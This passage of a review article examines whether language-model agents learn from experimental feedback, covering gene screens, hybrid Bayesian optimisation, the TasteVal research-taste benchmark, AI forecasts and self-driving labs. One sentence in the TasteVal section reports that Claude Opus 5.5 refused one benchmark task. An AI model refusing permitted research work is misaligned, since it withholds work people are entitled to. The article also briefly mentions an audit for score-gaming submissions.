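| −2 | −1.6 + 0.6 = −1.0 | −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 | C |

The result for A determines the next test, so a false result would misdirect the search. The method also needs someone to supply a good measure of similarity, and it starts with no knowledge of biology. A language model trained on the literature should therefore have the advantage in the first rounds, but it can keep that advantage only if it also learns from its results.

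### Shuffled results

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested whether BioDiscoveryAgent learns in this way. They gave one version of the agent its real results and another version shuffled results, in which each tested gene had another gene's result. An agent that learns from its results should find fewer hits when they are shuffled. The table gives the average number of hits over five screens, again with five rounds of 128 genes.

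| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| *Random choice, for comparison* | *30.3* | – |

None of the models did better with true results. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the agents choose from prior knowledge and don't use feedback. The two small models also had little useful knowledge, since Qwen did worse than random choice. Claude clearly knew something about genes, but that knowledge didn't help in every screen. In a screen for genes that affect tau protein in neurons, it had a lot to gain from learning, but with true results it found 31.6 hits, about the same as random choice (32.2).

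A classical method did learn from the same screens. Linear UCB, which assumes that a gene's effect is a weighted sum of the numbers describing the gene, found 84 hits on average when those numbers came from earlier knockout experiments. When they came from the two small language models, it found only 45 and 54. The Gaussian process that Gupta and colleagues tested found about 140 hits in one screen but did worse than random choice in the other four, so their claim that classical methods consistently beat the agents is too strong.

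### Eight hundred runs on cell images

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached the opposite conclusion with newer models and different data. They used the JUMP Cell Painting collection, for which laboratories stained cells with fluorescent dyes, photographed them and measured thousands of image features, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The agent had to find which of about 8,000 gene knockouts change a given feature. The researchers compared six language-model agents and two baselines, running each one ten times on each of ten features, for 800 runs in total.

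| Who chooses | Results the agent sees | Average hits |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process with UCB | True | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | True | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shuffled | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | True | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping a list of hypotheses | True, with other image features | 31.4 |

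Sonnet 4.6 found 44% more hits when it saw true results than when it saw none, and shuffling the results removed the whole gain. When the agent found a hit in a group of proteins that work together, it went on to test the rest of the group. The benefit ranged from 1.5 extra hits on one feature to 26 on another.

Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from seeing results, which could be chance. When it saw results, 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the library, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Software replaced these with random genes. Most of Sonnet 4.5's invalid proposals were real genes from sensible families, but the model had ignored the list of available genes. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that mistakes like this may have hidden learning in earlier studies. Proposing valid genes isn't enough by itself to get more hits, though. Without results, the share of invalid proposals fell from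 33% for Sonnet 4.5 to 3% for Sonnet 4.6, but the number of hits hardly changed.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Gupta and colleagues | Wainrib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model given shuffled results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Data | Five screens of over 18,000 genes | Ten image features, about 8,000 genes |
| Batches | 5 of 128 | 10 of 100 |
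| Share of genes tested | About 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Help with spotting patterns | None | Summaries of what the hits have in common |

The model is probably the most important difference, because Sonnet 4.5 gained little from the same data and prompts as Sonnet 4.6. The number of rounds may matter too. An agent with five rounds can react to results only four times, while one with ten rounds can react nine times. In the JUMP runs, the gap between agents with and without results grew as the rounds went on. Roohani and colleagues had earlier tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet over 30 rounds of 32 genes, on one of the screens that Gupta and colleagues later used. The agent did best when it knew both the goal and the results. An agent that saw results but didn't know the goal started badly but eventually overtook one that knew only the goal. This suggests that even the older model could learn given enough rounds,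 although the test covered only one screen.

The software's summaries also helped the agent. They listed the most common gene-name prefixes among the hits, which is useful because related genes often have similar names, such as POLR2A and POLR3B. The agent that kept hypotheses got a summary of other image features that changed along with the target. Because both versions of Sonnet 4.6 had help finding patterns, the experiment doesn't show how well the model would have done alone. Sonnet 4.5 had the prefix list too and gained little, so the list alone doesn't produce learning.

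Wainrib and colleagues describe their Gaussian process as deliberately conservative, because it measured similarity only from known interactions between proteins. Their agents' win over it therefore doesn't show that the agents would beat a well-designed classical method.

### When ignoring a result is right

Shuffling is a good test because it removes only the link between genes and results. The prompt keeps the same length, the same genes and the same number of hits. Removing the results would be a weaker test, because the longer prompt might itself help the model retrieve useful facts. The longer prompt evidently didn't help in this way in the JUMP runs, since the agent with shuffled results did slightly worse than the one with none.

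But an agent can use Bayes' rule perfectly and still show no effect. Suppose it expects a share $r_0$ of the genes in a family to be hits, and its prior evidence is worth $n_0$ tests. If it then tests $n$ genes from the family and finds $h$ hits, a standard Bayesian estimate of the share is

$$r = \frac{n_0 r_0 + h}{n_0 + n}$$

Suppose an agent expects 10% of the genes in family A and 4% of those in family B to be hits. It tests 20 genes from A and finds no hits. If its prior for A is worth 100 tests, its estimate falls to 8.3% (10/120), and it should continue with A. If the prior is worth only 10 tests, the estimate falls to 3.3% (1/30), and it should switch to B. With the stronger prior, the agent would stay with A whatever the 20 results were, so shuffling them couldn't change its choice.

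A strong prior is a poor defence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tau screen. Its choices there were no better than random, so any strong prior it had was misleading. Shuffling can't distinguish an agent that fails to update from one that updates correctly but started too confident in a wrong belief.

The gap between true and shuffled results also overstates what an agent gains from feedback, because shuffled results can leave it worse off than no results. Sonnet 4.6 found 10.9 more hits with true results than with shuffled ones, but only 8.9 more than with no results. On the three features where random choice found the fewest hits, it found 26% to 41% fewer hits with shuffled results than with none. Shuffling can do more harm to an agent that relies more on its results, so a fair test also needs a version with no results.

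An agent can also use its results badly. In one published JUMP run, the agent found a hit among the UBE2 genes in the seventh round, then tested 23 more genes from that family and found no hits. It still found 35 of the 152 hits, compared with 28 in a published run where the agent didn't see its results.

### Twenty screens and stronger models

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) replays 20 screens in ten rounds of 100 genes, about 5% of each library in total. It scores a method by its enrichment, roughly the number of hits the method finds divided by the number random choice would find.

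| Method | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| BioBO (Bayesian optimisation) | 2.59 | – |
| Probability-of-Hit (classical search) | 2.41 | – |

Results helped these models by only 8% and 10%, perhaps partly because the models already knew so much. Without results, Gemini found 4.4 times as many hits as random choice, while Sonnet 4.6 found only 1.9 times as many in the JUMP data. The name of an image feature probably gives a model less information about which genes matter than a description of a drug or a virus does.

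The best language models also beat the classical methods by nearly a factor of two, the reverse of what Gupta and colleagues reported. But Edwards and colleagues kept only screens whose hits an earlier Gemini model could partly predict from the description. This selection favours methods that rely on prior knowledge and may make feedback look less useful.

Gemini could still have learned more from its results. Enrichment rose to 5.67 when Gemini chose the first three batches and a small network trained on 1,349 earlier screens chose the rest. The network alone scored 4.83. It started slowly but kept improving as results came in, whereas Gemini started well and then levelled off. Some of the network's advantage must come from the earlier screens, so the gain can't be attributed only to better use of feedback.

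### Leaving the updating to software

Gupta and colleagues proposed a simpler method, called LLMNN, in which the language model names five genes and software fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to them. At best this found 91 hits per screen with Claude 4 Sonnet and 87 with the small Llama model, compared with 48 when the software picked the five genes at random. The model has to do very little. In one published run, it chose its second five genes by taking the first five hits on the list it had just received. The second batch still found 57 new hits, compared with 13 in the first. About two dozen of the 57 were ribosomal proteins related to one of the five chosen genes.

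This works less well for molecules, where similar structures don't always have similar properties. Linear UCB found 283 of the molecules with the highest ionisation energy, while LLMNN with Claude 4 Sonnet found 190. Linear UCB also did better on water solubility, but LLMNN did slightly better on a third property. Gupta and colleagues didn't shuffle the results for molecules, so the dispute about feedback is about genes.

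Other hybrids give the language model different jobs. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) cites the shuffling result as a reason to keep beliefs in a Gaussian process and use the language model only to suggest candidates. *LABO* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's predictions to explore widely and saves real experiments for regions where uncertainty is high. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) observes that most hybrids give the language model one fixed job, and proposes letting the agent decide when to use each classical tool. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) criticises designs in which a standard acquisition rule determines the final choice, because the language model's reasoning then influences that choice only indirectly.

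### Queries needed to reach the same result

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, have a language model write down competing explanations, and software then chooses the experiment on which they disagree most. For example, an enzyme's reaction rate might rise with the amount of its raw material, $s$, and level off, or it might fall again when there is too much:

$$v_1 = \frac{10s}{1+s}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{10s}{1+s+s^2/10}$$

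At $s = 1$ the two laws predict rates of 5.0 and 4.8, so a test there would hardly tell them apart. At $s = 20$ they predict 9.5 and 3.3, so one test should be enough. After each result, software refits the explanations, and the language model revises the set of them.

This system, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, recovered the correct form of 67.6% of altered physics laws. Bayesian optimisation recovered 24.5%, and GPT-4o-mini choosing its own experiments recovered 6.5%. On simulated gene networks, the system recovered the whole network in 31.1% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini by itself never did.

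Kabra and colleagues also measured how many more experiments each rival needed to match their system. This score is useful because it turns a difference in accuracy into a cost. If every experiment has the same price, a rival that needs 2.5 times as many makes the search 2.5 times as expensive. They report that the strongest rivals that choose their own experiments needed 2.6 to 3.1 times as many on the physics laws, 2.3 to 2.5 times as many on enzyme reactions and 3.9 to 4.6 times as many on gene networks. But these figures are only a rough guide, because other results in the paper conflict with them. In one analysis, the next-best method for gene networks was still behind after five times as many experiments, while in another, a method caught up with only 1.3 times as many.

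The comparison on enzyme reactions is also less favourable to LLM-AutoSciLab than it looks. It recovered 35.1% of the laws and Bayesian experimental design 31.6%, but the percentages imply that the two were tested on different sets of problems. LLM-AutoSciLab seems to have had 57 problems, 21 of them hard, and Bayesian experimental design 38, only three of them hard. On the nine easy problems, Bayesian experimental design recovered seven laws and LLM-AutoSciLab five. Bayesian experimental design chooses from a fixed list of standard mechanisms, which is enough when the list includes the right one. LLM-AutoSciLab's advantage was on the hard problems, where it recovered nine of the 21 laws.

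## Spending GPU hours on research: TasteVal

Kabra and colleagues counted experiments, but in machine learning computing time is a better measure, because one experiment can take many times as much computing as another. An agent can write a new training method in minutes, but it has to train a model on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to find out whether the method works. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 such experiments, mostly on very small language models. The experiments used 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, or about 65 hours each. Those that used reinforcement learning to train a model to write code averaged more than 400 hours, which would cost about $1,000 per experiment at $2.50 an hour.

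Researchers often call the ability to choose well among such experiments "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two skills.

### Designing without coding

In TasteVal, the model under test is the Researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't gain an advantage by programming better. Two language-model monitors enforce this division of labour. One rejects descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code. The other sends back reports in which the Coder offers advice or reveals scores on the hidden test data.

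Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a task that they decided not to use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small model on the selection and measures how well it predicts good text in each language. All nine languages count equally, but the pool has 1.21 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. In the published example, the first experiment gives every language an equal share without any filtering, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher then has to decide whether to spend the next few hours on better filters, different shares or another learning rate.

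Each run has 120 hours in total and 40 hours of GPU time, which is counted only while the GPU is busy. The Researcher can think as much as it likes within the 120 hours. It is instructed to use the whole GPU budget, so TasteVal can't show whether an agent knows when to stop.

For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

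### Turning scores into hours

The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end level, so the comparison uses $s^*$, the final score of the weaker run:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

$C(s^*)$ is the number of GPU hours the stronger run took to first reach $s^*$, or the whole budget for the weaker run. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model had finished with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. A model's overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

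A second measure, the performance multiplier, is the model's final score, regardless of time, on a scale where a simple baseline gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The model in the example finishes at 1.5, so its performance multiplier is 1.5.

The final score and the compute multiplier can grow at very different rates because progress usually slows during a run. Suppose the expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. Models that finish at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 have compute multipliers of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so each 0.1 gain in the final score doubles the multiplier.

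Counting all 40 hours for the weaker run also makes the measure unstable when the two runs' final scores are nearly equal. Suppose the expert reaches their best score at hour 25. A model that reaches the same score at hour 25 and later improves slightly gets a multiplier of 40/25 = 1.6, although both took the same time to reach that score. If the model instead finishes slightly behind the expert, it gets about 25/40 = 0.63. Runs often stop improving before the end, and only 43% of Fable 5.1's runs and 21% of GPT-5's improved after hour 30.

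Comparison with the experts is a poor measure of models that are much weaker or much stronger than they are. All models that finish below the expert's first submission get the same multiplier on that task, and a model that passes the expert's final score gets no credit for further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0 as references. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, giving the experts the release date of Opus 4.8, and then convert the result into expert units using models that can be compared with two neighbouring references. If such models have multipliers 1.5 times as high against the experts as against Opus 5.0, then Opus 5.0 counts as 1.5 experts. A newer model with a multiplier of 1.4 against Opus 5.0 would get 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 in expert units. The figures for the newest models therefore depend partly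 on how Opus 5.0 performed.

### Better than the best expert

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The table shows nine of the models. The last column is the number of experiments proposed per run.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
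| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| *Best expert on each task* | *1.00* | *1.00* | *49* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose whole interval lies above 1 in the standard setup. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, mostly for salary.

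The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores show no significant acceleration. The performance multiplier doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Progress slows within a run, which could explain much of this difference. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier roughly tripled and the compute multiplier rose about ninefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by only 63%, but the compute multiplier rose about eightfold. The recent gains came at scores where even a small improvement takes many more GPU hours. The acceleration matters to a lab that is short of GPUs, but it doesn't mean the results are improving faster.

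The experts still had some better habits than Fable 5.1. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea halfway.

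Other agents have measured this noise without being told to. The AI company Prime Intellect gave its research agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs tended to rank near the top. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the result slightly, but much less than changing the seed does. Comparing two recipes on a shared seed can therefore reveal smaller differences without extra compute. Prime Intellect's instructions drew attention to noise, which may explain why its agents checked more often than Fable 5.1 did.

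None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5.0 to classify 540 final submissions, and it classified all of them as tuning, combining or modifying known techniques. Every submission by the human experts did the same, so the models were no worse than people in this respect, at least on a 40-hour budget.

### How secure is the lead?

TasteVal has only eight tasks, so a single task can change a model's overall figure a lot. A model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and a tenfold increase on one task would raise the overall figure by a third. Opus 5.5's figure covers only seven tasks because the model refused to do the eighth. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored every model on those seven, Opus 5.5's figure barely changed, at 2.25.

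The small number of experts also adds uncertainty that the published intervals don't fully reflect. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs, but kept the reference results fixed. Tasks had three experts on average, so adding a single excellent or unlucky one could have moved the baseline. Taking the best of three also sets a high standard, since the models' figures are averages over all their runs. A different baseline would change how far ahead Opus 5.5 is, but should have much less effect on the doubling time.

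The experts may also have needed time to get used to the system. The monitor rejected 5.6 of their descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours, and rejections used no GPU time.

TasteVal's tasks give unusually good feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, has little noise and uses data similar to the hidden test data. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this feedback from four tasks, telling the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the normal feedback, and their performance might have fallen as much without it.

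Unlimited thinking is a problem because the compute multiplier counts only GPU time. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low effort to 1.29 at maximum effort. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to write 200,000 tokens between experiments before it could sit idle, unless the current experiment finished first. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling an experiment. On six tasks it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, and this version cost 53% more.

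Whether the extra thinking is worthwhile depends on the price of the experiments. At $2.50 an hour, TasteVal's GPU budget costs $100, so most of Opus 5.5's $282 goes to running the language models. Spending another $50 on thinking to halve the GPU time would save only $50, leaving the total unchanged. If each experiment occupied a thousand GPUs, the same $50 would save far more than it cost.

Another reason the result may not carry over to large laboratories is that TasteVal runs one experiment at a time, while they run many in parallel. Running experiments in parallel gives a researcher fewer chances to learn from one result before choosing the next test. A multiplier of 2 on TasteVal means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, which doesn't imply that half as many GPUs would be enough. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel computing is probably growing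 faster than the one they measured, but they didn't test this.

The sudden change in the trend is fairly robust, though its date is less certain. Of the model release dates tested as break points, the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 gave the best fit. Only six of the models in the fit came out before then, so the earlier rate is very uncertain (the interval for its doubling time is 6.6 to 54 months). In resampled data, the break fell on the same date 48% of the time and mostly on a nearby release otherwise. With the two newest models left out, a break still appeared in 82% of samples. Across all checks of this kind, the typical doubling time since the break was between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Analyzing only the first part of each run gave a longer doubling time, but it stayed within the original interval when that part was at least 10 GPU hours long.

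Two other possible problems seem minor. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code (a multiplier of 0.80) as when it worked through the Coder (0.84). After each run, an auditing agent looked for submissions that had broken the rules to get a better score, and it found none among the final submissions of the top four models.

### What the result does to forecasts

Forecasters care about research taste because it could speed up AI progress even if the supply of GPUs stopped growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence. Until TasteVal, the model's figures for taste came from expert judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's rate of improvement in taste with their own estimate. They took the other settings from Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 version of the model.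 That month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines than before in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All three had supported the design of TasteVal.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better taste alone causes accelerating progress | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

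Jaffe and Sherburn describe the TasteVal column as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. They assume that the recent trend continues, that it applies to research on far larger systems, and that taste in choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves equally fast.

That last assumption is questionable, because models are still weak at judging research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models read pairs of AI safety research proposals and predicted which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the field's broad directions but fell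 far short on concrete approaches. Both benchmarks reward agreement with human choices, so a model with better but unusual ideas would also score badly. They also measure taste at only one time, while the forecast depends on how quickly it improves.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed all of a laboratory's experiments and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for one key parameter. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range.

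In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that by the end of 2027 a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027. Their biggest piece of evidence was the independent evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. This estimate comes from a working laboratory, so it avoids generalising from small tasks, but METR wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

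### Guessing the result before paying for it

An agent that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, given the earlier experiments in each run. They divided each error by the typical change between one score and the next. Always guessing the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation in training keeps the error from going below about 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two numbers. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so better predictions of scores probably explain little of the recent jump in the compute multiplier.

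Choosing between experiments is easier than predicting their exact scores, because the agent only has to rank them correctly. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU for each task. At each step, the open model Qwen3.6-27B writes 15 candidate programs and compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The agent runs only the winner. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best published result.

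| How the agent picks from the 15 | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Comparing plans and code | 0.711 |
| Comparing after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 but paying for only the best | 0.748 |

Both ways of comparing candidates reached the random picker's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24, which TasteVal calls a compute multiplier of about 1.6. The pilot experiments slowed the agent down at first but had made up for the lost time by the end. They also achieved about 70% of the gain from always picking the best candidate. But always picking the best would raise the score by only 0.064, so most of the gap between the agent and the best published results has another cause, such as a lack of good candidates.

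Records of past experiments can improve predictions. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a change to a training recipe would help. They measured the correlation between its ranking of the changes and the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five settings, the average correlation was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, though less. For one small model, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89.

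Wang and colleagues then had the model pick 3 of 16 candidate experiments. Giving it records from the same setting reduced the loss from missing the best candidate by 58% on average. When an agent chose 24 experiments over several rounds, records from the same setting raised its best result by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

The correlation of 0.89 relied on records of 320 earlier experiments, which would have used about 5,700 GPU hours at the average rate for that setting. Using that much compute just to choose 24 experiments better isn't worthwhile, because those 24 take only about 430 hours. The method makes sense for a laboratory that already has the records or can reuse them many times.

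Past results can also mislead. A simple statistical method that looks for similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the training algorithm Muon would improve a model by 0.018. The variant had helped in other settings, but this model's recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 predicted, without seeing any past results, that the variant would make the model worse by 0.035.

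An agent can also start a training run and stop it early if it looks unpromising. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 11 language models the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, along with the run's settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth training curves, the best language model scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.62 of a curve-fitting program that used no other information about the experiment. On the much noisier curves from reinforcement learning, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program.

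The language models had a clear advantage when the early curve didn't show which run would finish ahead. In one set of runs, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20%. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would finish ahead in all 36 pairs. Picking the run currently ahead was right 46% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose one run to continue from each group of related training runs. The chosen runs finished very close to the best, with 34% to 43% less training than it would have taken to get the same result by continuing the current leaders. But none of the language models or other methods could reliably predict that a run would fail, so an agent would still spend GPU hours on many failed runs.

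## Agents in working laboratories

In chemistry and biology, an experiment uses up reagents and machine time, and the result may take a day or more to arrive. In a self-driving laboratory, a software agent chooses each experiment based on the results so far, and robots carry it out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this work as a cycle: represent what is known, select an experiment, turn it into a protocol, run it, analyse the data, update and repeat. Good automation speeds up most of this cycle regardless of how the agent chooses. A laboratory can therefore succeed because its agent chose well or because its robots ran so many experiments that even poor choices would have found something. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to run a second campaign on the same equipment with a different method of choosing experiments.

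### How much faster, and how much better

Two standard measures compare such campaigns. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define the acceleration factor as the number of experiments the reference campaign needs to reach a given result $y$, divided by the number the guided campaign needs. The enhancement factor is the guided campaign's best result after $n$ experiments, divided by the reference campaign's best after the same number:

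$$\mathrm{AF}(y) = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}(y)}{n_{\text{guided}}(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{EF}(n) = \frac{y^*_{\text{guided}}(n)}{y^*_{\text{ref}}(n)}$$

Suppose an agent and a random search both look for the conditions that give a chemical reaction the highest yield.

| Experiments so far | Best yield, random search | Best yield, agent | Enhancement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 60% | 88% | 1.5 |
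| 60 | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |

If the agent first reached an 80% yield at experiment 10 and the random search first reached it at experiment 60, the acceleration factor for that yield is 6. TasteVal's compute multiplier is the same kind of measure, but it counts GPU hours instead of experiments. Enrichment in the gene screens is a kind of enhancement factor.

The acceleration factor depends heavily on which result the methods have to reach. In one search for tough mechanical structures, the guided method matched the grid search's best result 18 times as fast as the grid search did, but reached its own best result 56 times as fast. The enhancement factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median one. If the median yield is 50% and the best possible is 95%, no agent can score above 1.9. An enhancement factor of 1.2 may mean that the agent chose badly or that there was little room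 for improvement.

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% directly measured the benefit of guided choice of experiments. The published acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be higher when there are more variables to adjust. Peak enhancement factors range from 1.1 to 23 across studies. The enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declines, because random search catches up once it has covered enough of the possibilities.

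The median of 6 does not predict how language-model agents will perform, because nearly all the guided campaigns used Bayesian optimisation or similar statistical methods, and most of the comparison methods were random searches or grids. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list come from new physical experiments; the rest come from replayed data or simulations. People are harder to beat than random choice. In a simulated one-variable problem, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed 10, an acceleration factor of 1.3. In a larger replayed problem, 50 chemists got yields 15% higher than the optimiser's over the first five experiments, but on average the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth.

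### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

The best-documented campaign run by a language model has no such comparison. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and software rejected designs the robots couldn't carry out. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698.

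Six rounds account for most of the mixtures.

| Round | Mixtures | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no earlier results |
| 1 | 1,656 | It saw the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | Staff began adding reagents that it had suggested |
| 3 | 3,211 | Staff improved the DNA and cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper with the $698 recipe |
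| 4 | 4,244 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 7,809 | Staff scored GPT-5's designs against an expert rubric |

Costs fell and output jumped in round 3, but so much changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better choices by GPT-5.

Some of the saving came from using less cell extract and DNA, amounts that GPT-5 didn't choose. These two ingredients make up over 90% of the published recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol already used less of both. Based on the published prices and yields, they cost about $1,530 per litre in the published recipe and $1,200 in the new one. At the published recipe's output of 2.4 grams of protein per litre, the smaller amounts alone would have saved about $137 per gram, half of the total saving of $276. GPT-5 may still deserve some credit for this half, since using less extract and DNA helps only if the rest of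 the mixture keeps the output up.

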